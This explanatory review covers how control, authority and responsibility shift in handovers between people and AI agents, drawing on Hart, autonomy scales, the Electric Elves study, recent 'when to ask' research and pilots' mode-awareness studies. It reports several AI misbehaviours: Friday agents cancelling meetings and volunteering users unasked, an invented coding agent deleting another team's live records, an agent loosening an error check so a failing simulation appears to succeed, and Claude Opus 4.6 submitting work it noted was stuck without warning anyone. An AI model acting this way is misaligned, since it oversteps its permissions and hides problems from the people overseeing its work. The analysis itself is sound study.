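# Who is responsible when control passes between people and AI agents

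## Control, authority and responsibility in a handover

People and machines now share many jobs, and who decides or acts often changes during a task. Such a change is called a handover. For example, an autopilot disconnects and the pilots fly by hand, or a partly automated car sounds an alarm and its driver takes the wheel. A coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit files and run commands toward a goal, might need a person's approval for each command at the start of an evening and run commands without approval by the end. Handovers can go from person to machine, from machine to person, or from one software agent to another.

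When something goes wrong around a handover, responsibility often has not moved with the work. A person may still have permission to intervene, and still take the blame, after losing any practical chance of intervening. Or the work may pass between so many participants that each can blame someone else. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers have all written about the problem, often using the same words in different senses.

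### What the words mean

Control is the ability to change what happens next. A person has it only if they have information about the situation, a means of acting on it and enough time to act, whatever their job title. Authority is permission to decide or act, whether or not the person is able to. Permission to act also differs from permission to change who acts. For example, a co-pilot may be flying the aircraft while the captain keeps the right to take back the controls at any moment.

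Responsibility generally means being the one to whom an outcome is properly attributed, but the word has several senses. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated them with a story about a sea captain, which Karin Boxer quotes and analyses in a chapter of Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone on the ship. This is role responsibility, which covers the duties that come with a post. The captain got drunk every night of the voyage and was causally responsible for the loss of the ship. The captain blamed the winter storms, which can be responsible only in this causal sense. The courts found the captain legally responsible in criminal and civil proceedings, and the captain remains morally responsible for the deaths.

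Adding a sober first mate at the wheel to the same story shows how control differs from authority. The captain, drunk in the cabin, has full authority over the ship but no control of it, while the mate can turn the ship but has no permission to leave the captain's course.

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, adapt Hart's list to AI systems and set a low bar for causal responsibility. An actor is a cause of an outcome if the actor's contribution was a necessary part of some set of conditions that were together sufficient to produce it. The captain's drinking could meet this test, and so could the storms and the owner who hired him. The other senses of responsibility are narrower. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, as summarised in *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), expresses them as questions: whose duty was it to do something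 about this, who is answerable for it, and who is liable?

How the senses of responsibility depend on one another is less settled. Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as a necessary condition of both moral responsibility and legal liability. *What's my role?* (2024), which applies their scheme to safety-critical systems, keeps the condition for moral responsibility but allows that someone can be vicariously responsible without having helped cause the outcome. That fits the law better, since an employer can be liable for an employee's negligence without having done anything wrong. An organisation can therefore be legally responsible for what happened in a handover it took no part in.

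According to Porter and colleagues, an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but it cannot have duties. No legal system recognises it as a person, and they argue that it has no moral duties either, because it cannot choose to act differently. So when an agent takes over a task, the duties attached to that task stay with people.

Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome to others and to face consequences for it. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) illustrates why an agent cannot be accountable. A scientist who knowingly loosens an error check so that a failing simulation appears to succeed risks their career, while an agent that makes the same change has no career to lose. Engineers may alter the agent or shut it down, but the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it.

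Accountability and authorship can also belong to different people. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a practice in which a software maintainer adopts another contributor's fix, keeps that contributor's name on it and submits it. The contributor remains the author, while the maintainer becomes accountable for the decision to include the fix.

### Kinds of handover

A pilot who switches on the autopilot in level flight makes a planned handover and can wait for a good moment. If the autopilot disconnects because a sensor has failed, the handover is forced, and the pilots have to take control of the aircraft in whatever state it is in. Control can also be forced from a person to a machine, as when a car brakes by itself because the driver would react too late.

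A handover may cover the whole task or part of it. Cruise control takes over a car's speed but leaves the steering to the driver. Driving researchers also distinguish traded control, in which person and machine take turns, from shared control, in which both act on the same task at once, for example by both applying force to the steering wheel. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) presents a debate about the two approaches and the pitfalls of automation. The choice matters for responsibility because shared control may lack the moment of transfer that traded control has.

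A handover can be announced or silent. Pilots use fixed phrases when one takes the controls from the other, so that both know who is flying. A handover is silent when a machine stops doing part of its job without any signal. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2021) describes the dangerous case, in which the driver believes the car has control, the car's software records the driver as in control, and the vehicle is in a critical state.

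Changing a setting or saying a word is enough to hand over authority, but the receiver gains control only if it also has the information, means and time to use that authority.

### Levels of autonomy

An autonomy level is how much a system may do before a person must decide or approve. The best-known scale, which Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000, has ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help and the person does everything. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upward it acts without waiting for anyone. It always reports afterwards at level 7, reports only on request at level 8, reports only if it decides to at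 level 9, and ignores the person altogether at level 10. A person needs information to exercise control, so they can lose some control from one level to the next even when their permission to intervene looks the same. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also applied the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, so one machine can have a high level for some of these and a low level for others. A design in which the level changes during operation has adjustable autonomy, and each change is a handover.

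Inagaki and Sheridan argue that whether a person must have final authority at every level depends on the context, because human capabilities are limited and authority is linked to responsibility.

### Matching responsibility to control

The usual principle is that responsibility should match control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. They use "ability" in a sense close to control, which includes perceiving the situation, deciding and acting, along with having the necessary tools and time. A driver lacks the tools if the car has no steering wheel, and lacks the time if the car raises an alarm only at the last second. Giving a person the final say does not give them the missing ability. For example, a manager who signs off an AI system's hiring recommendations without engaging in the assessment has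 authority over who gets the job but little ability to exercise it.

Jarmak turns the principle into a check for software teams. For every role the organisation calls accountable, the team lists what that role can authorise, alter, stop or reverse, and tests those powers with the role's own login instead of an administrator's. If the powers fall short, the organisation can grant the missing ones or move the responsibility to someone who already has them. The check is supported more by argument than by measurement. Jarmak found no strong evidence on the practice, and no estimate of how often software organisations fail to match responsibility with powers.

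One mistake in assigning responsibility is to make someone answer for what they could not control. Jarmak observes that after an incident, organisations often choose the engineer who approved the action, was monitoring the system or happened to be on call, and so assign responsibility by proximity. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone. Impossible duties can make this outcome more likely long before any accident. Porter and colleagues hold that a role's duties should be practically achievable, and they cite instantaneous human takeover of an automated vehicle as an expectation that fails this test.

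The opposite failure is that nobody is responsible. Matthias (2004) named it in *The responsibility gap*, which starts from ordinary products. A manufacturer passes control of a device to its operator by specifying in a manual how it will behave, so that the operator can predict what it will do. If a properly used candle burns the house down, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

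Matthias then considers a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio during a sandstorm, when signals take 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole. The technician had too little control to be responsible, nobody else was at fault, and society bears the loss as it does with other accidents. In a second version, the vehicle steers itself, learns on Mars which ground is easy to cross, and again falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that caused the loss. The programmer can say that the software was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered after landing. Matthias expected the same pattern in lifts, cancer diagnosis and household robots, and defined the responsibility gap as the growing class of machine actions for which nobody has enough control to assume responsibility.

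The argument depends heavily on prediction, and an obvious reply is that somebody chose to put an unpredictable machine to work. Matthias allows in a note that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such a lift without proper warnings, but treats that as a separate point. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) make the earlier choice central in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. Their example is a research-group lead whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Checking each message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, but the lead can decide beforehand what it may do and which matters it must refer back. They argue that whoever sets those terms is answerable for what follows, even without fault, because that person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions.

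An earlier opportunity to prevent harm closes the responsibility gap only to the extent that it gave someone control. A person who could have forbidden an agent to delete anything, and saw no need to, had a real choice. Someone who had no way to foresee the harm had much less of a choice, and holding that person responsible starts to look like blaming them for something they had little control over. A gap can also arise without a machine that learns. When several people each contribute a little to an outcome, as they do in most handovers involving software agents, it may be hard to say fairly which of them should answer for it.

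### An invented example

The following invented case involves a developer, a coding agent, a subagent (a second agent that the coding agent starts and instructs) and a platform team, which manages the company's shared systems and access to them.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Months earlier | The platform team grants the credentials that the agent will use. |
| 21:00 | The developer starts the agent, with approval required for each action. |
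| 21:20 | The developer approves a plan to clean up old customer data. |
| 21:25 | The developer turns on automatic approval and leaves. |
| 21:50 | The agent passes part of the job to the subagent. |
| 22:10 | After three blocked actions, the agent sends an approval request to the developer's phone. The developer approves it in eight seconds. The command deletes live records that belong to another team. |

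Automatic approval is a permission mode in which rules or a second model, instead of a person, decide whether a coding agent's action may run. Turning it on at 21:25 was a planned and announced handover from person to machine. On the ten-level scale, the agent moved from level 5 to level 7 or above, depending on how much it reported back. At 21:50, one agent handed part of the task to another. The developer had left by then and may not have known about this second handover.

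The agent was stuck, so the decision came back to the developer at 22:10, a time the developer had not chosen. The developer certainly had authority over that one command and the means to refuse it. It is less clear whether the developer had control, which depends on whether the phone showed which records the command would delete and whether the request could have waited while the developer found out. If the phone showed the records and nothing was pressing, the developer chose to take only eight seconds. If it showed only a line of code, a longer look might not have helped.

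The developer's approval was one cause of the deletion. Another was that the platform team had granted the credentials the command needed, although that team took no part in the evening's handovers.

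## Deciding when to transfer control

In many systems, the agent decides whether to hand over control. It can act alone or pass the decision to a person, who may know more but may also be busy, driving or asleep. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) treat this choice as the central problem of adjustable autonomy. They tested their answer in a system their own research group used for months.

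### Rules that decide once

Earlier systems usually applied one test and did not revisit the result. In some, the agent handed over control if doing so had the higher expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood). In others, it handed over control if it was too uncertain, if a mistake could do serious harm, or if it lacked the ability to decide.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) illustrates the expected-utility test with LookOut, a calendar assistant. When someone opens an email, LookOut estimates the probability that they want to schedule something. Suppose opening the calendar is worth 1 if the user wants it and 0 if not, while doing nothing is worth 0.4 if the user wants the calendar and 1 if not. Opening it is then the better choice when the probability is above 0.625. At lower probabilities, LookOut can ask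 the user instead.

If the user ignores the question, LookOut apologises and disappears. This does little harm because nobody else is waiting for the answer, but in a team, one person's silence can hold up everyone. Scerri and colleagues therefore object that the earlier tests did not account for the harm a wrong or late decision does to the rest of the team, and that the agent had to commit either to acting alone or to waiting, with no plan in case the reply never came.

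### The first version of Electric Elves

Electric Elves was a team of software agents at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Each user had an agent called Friday, which tracked the user's location, rescheduled meetings, offered the user as a speaker for research presentations and ordered lunch. Friday's hardest and most frequent task was judging whether the user would reach a meeting on time. The user could usually judge this better than Friday, but Friday could not keep interrupting to ask.

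The first version of Friday learned two decision trees (branching sets of rules) from the user's past answers, one for choosing what to do and the other for choosing whether to ask the user. After asking, Friday waited indefinitely for a reply while the other attendees sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a time limit, so Friday acted on its own if the user didn't reply within five minutes.

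Letting the agent take over after five minutes helped, but it did not make the agent any better at deciding, and serious failures followed. One Friday agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another volunteered its user for a presentation that the user did not want to give and cancelled a meeting with the division director, in both cases because it had generalised too far from its training examples. A Friday agent also postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, because its rules did not account for the nuisance to everyone else.

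### Transfer-of-control strategies

Scerri and colleagues describe a problem of adjustable autonomy by six elements, written ⟨A, α, ρ, ≍, d, E⟩.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the meeting case |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent | Friday |
| α | The joint activity | The attendees meet |
| ρ | The agent's role in it | Making sure the user arrives at the scheduled time |
| ≍ | Constraints that link this role to other people's roles | Everyone arrives at the same time |
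| d | The decision | Whether the user will attend at that time |
| E | Those who could make the decision | The user and Friday |

The agent can give the decision to anyone in E, including itself. It can also accept a penalty to change the constraints, for example by postponing the meeting. A transfer-of-control strategy is a planned sequence of these steps that ends when someone makes the decision. In strategy notation, A means that the agent has control of the decision, H means that the human user has control of it, and D means that the agent changes the constraints.

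The earlier tests allowed only A, in which the agent decides alone, and H, in which it hands the decision to a person and waits indefinitely. The version of Friday with a time limit followed H(5)A, in which the agent asks the person, waits five minutes, then acts. In ADH, the agent first tries to decide, which may fail if other tasks are using its computing power. It then postpones to gain time, and finally gives the decision to the person. In ADAH, the agent tries again after postponing, before it gives the decision to the person.

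### What a strategy is worth

Four things determine the expected utility of a strategy: how good each party's decision is likely to be, how soon that party is likely to make it, what the team loses by waiting, and what a postponement costs and gains. If the party in charge decides at time t, the result is worth EQ(t) − W(t), where EQ is the expected quality of the decision and W is the cost of waiting until then. If P(t) is the probability density of a decision at time t, the strategy as a whole is worth

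EU = ∫ P(t) × [EQ(t) − W(t)] dt

When the decision passes to another party, that party's P and EQ replace those of the previous decision-maker. A postponement has a fixed cost and moves the team back to an earlier, lower point on the waiting-cost curve.

This invented example uses five-minute periods instead of continuous time. A meeting is due to start, and Friday's user has not said whether they are coming. The user's decision is worth 10 and Friday's is worth 4, because Friday is wrong more often. In each period, a user who has not yet replied has a 0.3 probability of replying. The other attendees lose 1 from waiting in the first period, 2 in the second, 4 in the third and 8 in the fourth. They then leave, after which a reply is worth nothing.

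Friday could ask and wait (H). Or it could ask, wait one period, postpone the meeting by ten minutes at a cost of 2, and act alone if there is still no reply after that (HDA). The postponement has no waiting cost because the other attendees do something else in the meantime.

| When the user replies | Probability | Value of "ask and wait" | Value of "ask, delay, then act" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 minutes | 0.300 | 9 | 9 |
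| 5 to 10 minutes | 0.210 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 to 15 minutes | 0.147 | 3 | 7 |
| 15 to 20 minutes | 0.103 | −5 | 1 (Friday has already acted) |
| Not within 20 minutes | 0.240 | −15 | 1 (Friday has already acted) |
| Expected utility | | 0.5 | 5.5 |

Acting at once would be worth 4 and H(5)A would be worth 4.8, so asking, delaying and then acting (HDA) is the best of the four strategies. The ranking depends on how likely the user is to reply. If the user is driving and the chance of a reply is only 0.05 per period, acting at once is best, because it is still worth 4 while HDA falls to 2.0 and H to −11.5. If the user is at a desk and the chance is 0.8, H is worth 8.4 and HDA 8.6, so it makes little difference whether Friday has a plan for when the user doesn't reply.

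Scerri and colleagues reach similar conclusions in general form. The agent should take the decision back once the expected harm from further waiting exceeds the advantage of having the person decide. If that harm does not accelerate and the chance of a reply stays constant, the agent may be right to wait forever. A postponement helps most when a reply is neither very unlikely nor almost certain. In the invented example, adding the postponement to H(5)A gains 1.25 when the chance of a reply is 0.5 per period, but only 0.2 when it is 0.95, and it loses 1.3 when it is 0.05.

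### Planning with a Markov decision process

A strategy that suits a user at a desk may be wrong once the user has left the building. The researchers estimated that users took an average of five minutes to answer at a workstation and an hour on a handheld device. To let Friday change its plan as circumstances changed, they used a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of choices under uncertainty. It lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward or penalty for each step. The next state depends only on the current state and action. Standard algorithms can then compute a policy, which gives the best action in every state.

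For a meeting, the state included who controlled the decision, whether the user had replied, where the user was and how long remained before the meeting. Each meeting had 2,800 states. Friday could ask, wait, postpone, or announce that the user would or would not attend. The model rewarded a successful meeting, with an extra reward if the user was there. It penalized keeping people waiting, rescheduling and contacting the user, with a larger penalty for a message to a phone than for a box on a computer screen. An infinite penalty effectively banned a fourth postponement. The model treated any answer from the user as correct.

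### Electric Elves in use

Ten people used Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000. The agents ran day and night and monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings postponed or cancelled, and their agent, called Friday, usually made at least half of the postponements on its own. Some users started coming to meetings a minute or two early, in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

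None of the four failures happened again. One long postponement now scored better than many short ones, and the large penalty for wrongly cancelling a meeting made Friday ask before cancelling. This is good evidence that planning fixed those failures, but weaker evidence that Friday usually chose well, because the users included the system's designers, and Scerri and colleagues admit that subjective feedback made it hard to say which decisions were best.

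Planning on this scale was not always necessary. The agents also held auctions to choose speakers for research presentations, and conditions varied so little between auctions that the researchers could replace the Markov model with three lines of code. When they tested the short program on logs of past auctions, it closed them within hours of when the full model had.

The researchers varied the penalty for rescheduling and counted the states in which Friday's computed policy was to ask the user. The count was highest at middling penalties, where Friday was unsure what to do. When the penalty was low, mistakes did little harm and Friday could decide alone. When it was very high, Friday could confidently decide against rescheduling. The count also peaked in the middle when they varied the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, but at the high end Friday acted alone because waiting for an answer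 would do too much harm, even though its own decision was likely to be poor. An agent that maximises expected utility may therefore leave people out of some of the decisions where delay does the most harm.

Users also wanted a say in when Friday asked them. The researchers gave them a tool for setting safety constraints, which forbid or require actions or states. Some users banned moving meetings to lunchtime. A user could also make Friday hand over the decision five minutes before a meeting if Friday had already told colleagues whether the user was coming. A large enough benefit can outweigh a penalty but not a constraint. Constraints also restrict earlier steps, because Friday must avoid any action that could lead to a forbidden state. In one version of the model, ten constraints collected from all the users removed 1,180 of the 2,760 states.

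### Receiving control without knowing it

A user's constraint can guarantee that Friday asks a question, but not that the user sees it. In the Markov model, the user becomes the "controlling entity" as soon as Friday sends the question. Scerri and colleagues note that an agent may not know whether the person is aware of having the decision, for example because it doesn't know whether they have read its email. Until the user reads the email, they have authority over the decision but no control.

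The expected-utility calculation treats every failure to respond alike because the effect on the team is the same, but the users differ in responsibility. A user who never saw the question had no information, one who saw it and ignored it chose not to act, and one who was still checking the facts when time ran out may have had too little time. Unless the system asks for an acknowledgement, a log may show only that each user had the decision for ten minutes.

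Another problem is that ADH and ADAH give the person the decision last, after the agent has failed and used up some of the time, when a good outcome has become less likely. This may still be the best plan for the team, since a small chance of a good decision is better than none. The coding agent in the earlier invented case similarly turned to the developer's phone after three blocked actions.

Under H(5)A, the agent takes the decision back if the person doesn't answer within five minutes, and the person may still be writing a reply without knowing this has happened. When Friday cancelled the weekly research meeting, its user was David Pynadath, one of the researchers on the project. In most workplaces, the person who missed the five-minute limit would not be able to change it.

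### Agents that learn when to ask

Several recent methods train an agent to judge when it needs help. *PACT* (2026) does this for robots that assist people. In one version, the designers set one penalty for interrupting a person and another for acting wrongly without asking. The robot asks when its estimated probability that it should ask exceeds the first penalty divided by the second. If the penalty for a mistake is ten times the penalty for an interruption, the threshold is 0.1.

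Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, considers an agent that can pass a task to a stronger model partway through. The agent keeps estimating its chance of success, and hands over when it expects continuing to be worse overall than deferring. How well the method works depends on calibration, meaning how closely the predicted chances match the actual success rate. Shaikh identifies the method's most important failure as an agent carrying on because it is wrong but confident.

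Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether coding agents ask for help when they should. They removed or obscured several necessary facts in each of 300 software and database tasks, mostly so that an agent would notice the gaps only after starting work. The agent could ask a simulated person questions. With all the facts supplied, four leading models of the time solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the software tasks within three attempts. When the models had to find the gaps and ask, the best results were 39% on the database tasks and 9% on the software tasks.

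OpenAI's models seldom detected that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 did so more often but did not always act on it. In 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted the work anyway, without passing on the warning a person would have needed.

Training can make models better at asking questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for each useful question and for the share of gaps it had found by the end, and penalised irrelevant or repeated questions. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks. Newer models are much better at asking. On Scale Labs' public ranking for the benchmark, Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.7 and GPT-6 Astra has 65.3. Both scores exceed the best results that Trinh and colleagues found when models had to ask, for either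 tasks solved or question quality.

The language-model agents in *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (2026) can defer to a human expert. They then use the expert's answer in place of their own and keep it as training material, so the expert may also influence later decisions that the agents make without asking.

Scerri and colleagues planned for one decision at a time, and left for future work the problem that a user with many decisions to make will answer each one more slowly. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study several agents that share one busy person. An agent that lacks a fact can search for it, continue with other work or ask. The aim is to minimise the total penalty for delays, searches, interruptions and the person's answering time. In one of their examples, an agent with no other work should ask at once if the penalty for an interruption is up to 1.5,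 after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. An agent with other work may do better to ask sooner, because it can keep working while it waits.

Wang and colleagues prove that no method that scores each task separately can always put the questions in the best order, because the best order depends on which other questions are waiting. Their method considers tasks in pairs. In 864 simulated cases, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and 18% to 31% below that of three common rules. They also compare two ways for an agent to ask a question. In one, the agent can withdraw the question if it finds the answer itself. In the other, the agent hands the question off and stops looking. Allowing withdrawal can lower the total cost, but it leaves unclear whether the person or the agent will settle the question until one of them does.

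These methods weigh errors, delays, interruptions and successful outcomes, and none of the penalties or rewards depends on who will be responsible. Two strategies with equal expected utility therefore count as equally good, even if one gives the person ten minutes to decide and the other ten seconds. A designer could add a penalty for handing a decision to someone who has no time to make it. But if the penalty were too high, the agent might not call for help in an emergency, when even a small chance of help is worth having. A constraint on last-minute handovers would be simpler, but the agent would need a safe alternative, such as stopping.

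### Giving authority to the better-informed party

Engineers in this field often use "responsibility" to mean the job of deciding. *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004) applies transfer-of-control strategies to many drones and a few people, and describes giving the people "responsibility for key coordination decisions". The responsibility allocated in *World-Model-Aware Responsibility Allocation in Heterogeneous Logistics Systems* (Markaj, Jobs and Gehlhoff, 2026) is also authority to decide. There, a central control system directs self-driving vehicles among conveyors, handling stations and manually operated machines.

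Markaj and colleagues give authority over each decision to either the control system or the vehicle, depending on which has the better world model (its internal picture of its surroundings) for that decision. The control system has the wider view, but the vehicle's sensors may have newer information about what is in front of it. Authority can pass to the vehicle when it comes close to a machine, when its sensor readings conflict with the central data, when those data are too old, or when the machine is not fully automated. Authority returns to the control system when the vehicle has finished with the machine. If neither has a reliable picture, the vehicle stops and waits for clearance.

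In a simulation, the control system sent two vehicles to the same transfer point, which its data wrongly showed as ready. Under fixed central authority, both vehicles went ahead and were deadlocked after 12 seconds. With movable authority, the first vehicle took over at 7 seconds and its sensors corrected the central data. The control system held the second vehicle back, and both completed their transfers.

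Markaj and colleagues also sort deadlocks by who had authority at the time. Neither party may have had it, it may still have been passing from one to the other, or the parties may have been acting on conflicting world models. This could help an investigator, because two machines that block each other need different repairs in each case.

Moving authority to the party with better information fits the principle that nobody should have more authority than ability. The evidence so far comes from one simulated scenario, in which the researchers set by hand how close a vehicle must be, or how old the central data must be, before authority moves. Neither machine has duties, so after a real collision, which of them had authority might matter less than who chose these thresholds and what that person could have known about the risk.

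## Noticing that control has moved

An Electric Elves user could miss a handover by not reading an email. Pilots sometimes miss one even while looking at the display that shows it, and aviation researchers have been studying why since the 1980s.

A modern airliner has a flight management system, a computer in which the pilots enter a route and targets for height and speed. The system can then fly the aircraft from take-off to landing. It has several modes, and the active one determines what it controls and which target it follows. For example, it holds a compass heading in one mode and follows the stored route in another. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, define mode awareness as the ability to track and anticipate what an automated system does. A pilot therefore needs to know both the current mode and what will end it.

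An automation surprise occurs when a system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect. Earl Wiener, who surveyed pilots of early computerised airliners, summed up their surprises in three questions: what is it doing, why did it do that, and what will it do next? Sarter and Woods added a fourth, about how the crew got the aircraft into its current mode.

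### How pilots lose track

The flight management system that Sarter and Woods studied offered at least five ways to change altitude. Pilots could choose the one that suited the situation, but they had to know how each worked and remember which was active. Information about the modes and their targets was spread over several displays.

The same input can have different effects in different modes. Sarter and Woods give the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed at Bangalore in 1990. On that aircraft, selecting a lower altitude while within 200 feet of the previous target also switches the system to a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle and the aircraft descends steeply to keep up its speed. The pilot apparently did not realise the aircraft was so close to the earlier target, and so had no reason to expect a change of mode. The crew discovered the change 10 seconds before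 impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

Modes can also change without a command. On the Boeing 737-300, a pilot may set the system to climb at a fixed rate. If that rate is too high to keep a safe speed, the system switches to a mode that protects the speed, and the rate of climb can change sharply. Other changes are routine, as when the aircraft reaches its target altitude and the system starts to hold it there.

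Weak feedback makes all of this harder to notice. A short label on a display may be the only sign of a new mode, so pilots have to look at the right place at the right time. Woods and Sarter (1998) found in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* that crews usually discover a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour instead of the displays, for example when it flies through the altitude where they expected it to level off. By then there may be little time to recover. Woods and Sarter conclude that surprises are most likely when a system acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, its users don't fully understand it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

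Wiener called equipment "clumsy" if it helped most when pilots had little to do and required the most work when they were busy. Mode changes fit this description because they cluster in climbs and descents, when pilots also have to talk to air traffic control and configure the aircraft.

### What pilots reported

In Wiener's survey, about 55% of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year's experience on the aircraft agreed that the automation still surprised them. About 20% agreed that they still did not understand some of its modes and features.

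Sarter and Woods put similar statements to 737-300 pilots at one airline and asked for detailed descriptions of surprises. Of 887 pilots, 135 replied, and 45% of them said there were still modes and features they did not understand. Pilots who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply, so the descriptions are more informative than the percentage. Twenty-eight reports were about mode changes the pilots had not commanded, and 38 were about the calculations behind automatic climbs and descents.

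In one case, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of 31,000. The crew did so but left the old cruising altitude in the computer. At the point where the descent should have started, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190 while they worked out why. Once they started the descent, the system put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

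Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews train for the 737-300. The pilots soon learned the standard procedures, but in the last sessions many still did not fully understand how the modes worked together.

### What pilots missed in the simulator

Sarter and Woods recruited 20 airline pilots for their experiment. Fourteen had experience on the 737-300, and six were about to finish a stage of their training for it. Each flew a simulated trip of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor acting as the other pilot and as air traffic control. The researchers included events designed to expose gaps in the pilots' knowledge and asked them questions during quiet periods.

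Just before take-off, 20 pilots were each asked how they would abandon it at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which automatically sets engine power, will push the throttles forward again after the pilot pulls them back, unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen pilots didn't mention disconnecting the autothrottle. Of the four who did, one thought it was just standard procedure and did not know what it was for.

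| Task or question | Result among 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Abandon a take-off at 40 knots | 16 did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle |
| Predict the two main mode indications during take-off | 12 named only one, and 3 named neither |
| Say when the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 15 did not know the altitude |
| Leave the automatic approach mode | 7 knew no way, and 7 others suggested at least one way that would not work |
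| Explain how the system controls speed in two kinds of automatic descent | 11 did not know for one kind, and 12 for the other |

The researchers also cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The main sign was that some markings vanished from a display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display.

These figures do not measure how often pilots make such errors in service, because Sarter and Woods chose situations they already knew to be difficult, and several tests asked pilots to describe an action instead of performing it. Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. The experiment does show that someone can operate a system competently every day without knowing what it will do in an unusual situation.

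Pilots may not notice these gaps. One participant said after the simulator tasks, "I never knew that I did not know this." In the survey, 67% of pilots with at least 1,200 hours on the aircraft disagreed that there were modes they did not understand, compared with 28% of those with less experience. Yet in the simulator, the experienced pilots did much better than the trainees on only three of the tasks that tested their knowledge.

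A later study, *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises* by Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, also suggests that experience is not enough. It analysed questionnaires in which 178 airline pilots explained why properly working automation had behaved unexpectedly. In the easiest case, the aircraft overshot its turn towards the runway, as it might have done under manual control, and 83% of the pilots who considered it gave only correct explanations. Only 21% did so when the aircraft missed its required altitudes during a descent that depended on calculations the pilots could not see. Neither flying hours nor experience with automation predicted who would do well.

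The A320's automation is more autonomous than the 737-300's. The same two Ohio State researchers later collected accounts of surprises from A320 pilots and studied the aircraft in full simulated flights, where mode errors and surprises still occurred. A person who is wrong about the mode of a simple device usually has to do something before any harm follows, but an autonomous system can carry on for a long time by itself, so the error may be a failure to intervene.

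### Comparing the machine with the user's understanding

Asaf Degani, a human-factors researcher, developed a way to find mode problems in a design before they cause an accident. The analyst draws a diagram of the machine's states and the events that move it between them, then compares the diagram with what the user knows and can see. In *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, Andre and Degani (1997) demonstrate the approach with an incident in Degani's own car.

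Degani was driving in slow traffic on a rainy night and set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, Degani pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles, forgetting that the cruise control was still on. On the exit ramp, Degani released the accelerator and expected the car to keep slowing down. Just below 40, the cruise control took over with a jolt, and Degani lost control of the car as it entered an intersection, which was luckily empty.

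A simplified version of this cruise control, without the off switch and the resume button, has three modes:

- **Standby:** the driver controls the speed.
- **Active:** the car holds the set speed.
- **Override:** the driver is going faster than the set speed, but the car will return to Active when it slows to that speed.

Suppose a driver knows only Standby and Active, and believes that pressing the accelerator cancels the cruise control. The analyst starts both models in Standby and applies each event to both.

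| Event | Machine's mode | Mode the driver believes it is in |
|---|---|---|
| Driver sets the speed to 40 | Active | Active |
| Driver accelerates to 60 | Override | Standby |
| Driver releases the accelerator and slows to 45 | Override | Standby |
| Speed falls to 40 | Active | Standby |

The models diverge as soon as the driver accelerates, but the driver gets no sign of it until the speed falls to 40. Braking at any point would return both models to Standby, so a driver could hold the wrong belief for years without noticing. Three machine modes and two driver beliefs make six possible pairs. Trying every event from every pair shows that four pairs can occur, and that the machine and the driver disagree in two of them. An analyst can find these two on paper, without waiting for an accident.

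Teaching the driver about Override would correct the driver's mental model but would not fully solve the problem. Andre and Degani point out that the switches in Degani's car were in the same position whether the cruise control was waiting to resume or had never been set, and the car had no indicator light. Even a driver who understood the system perfectly would have had to remember what they had done ten miles earlier. Andre and Degani therefore test a design by asking whether someone who understands the machine but remembers nothing can tell from the display what it will do next. This simplified cruise control would pass if it had a light that came on only in Override.

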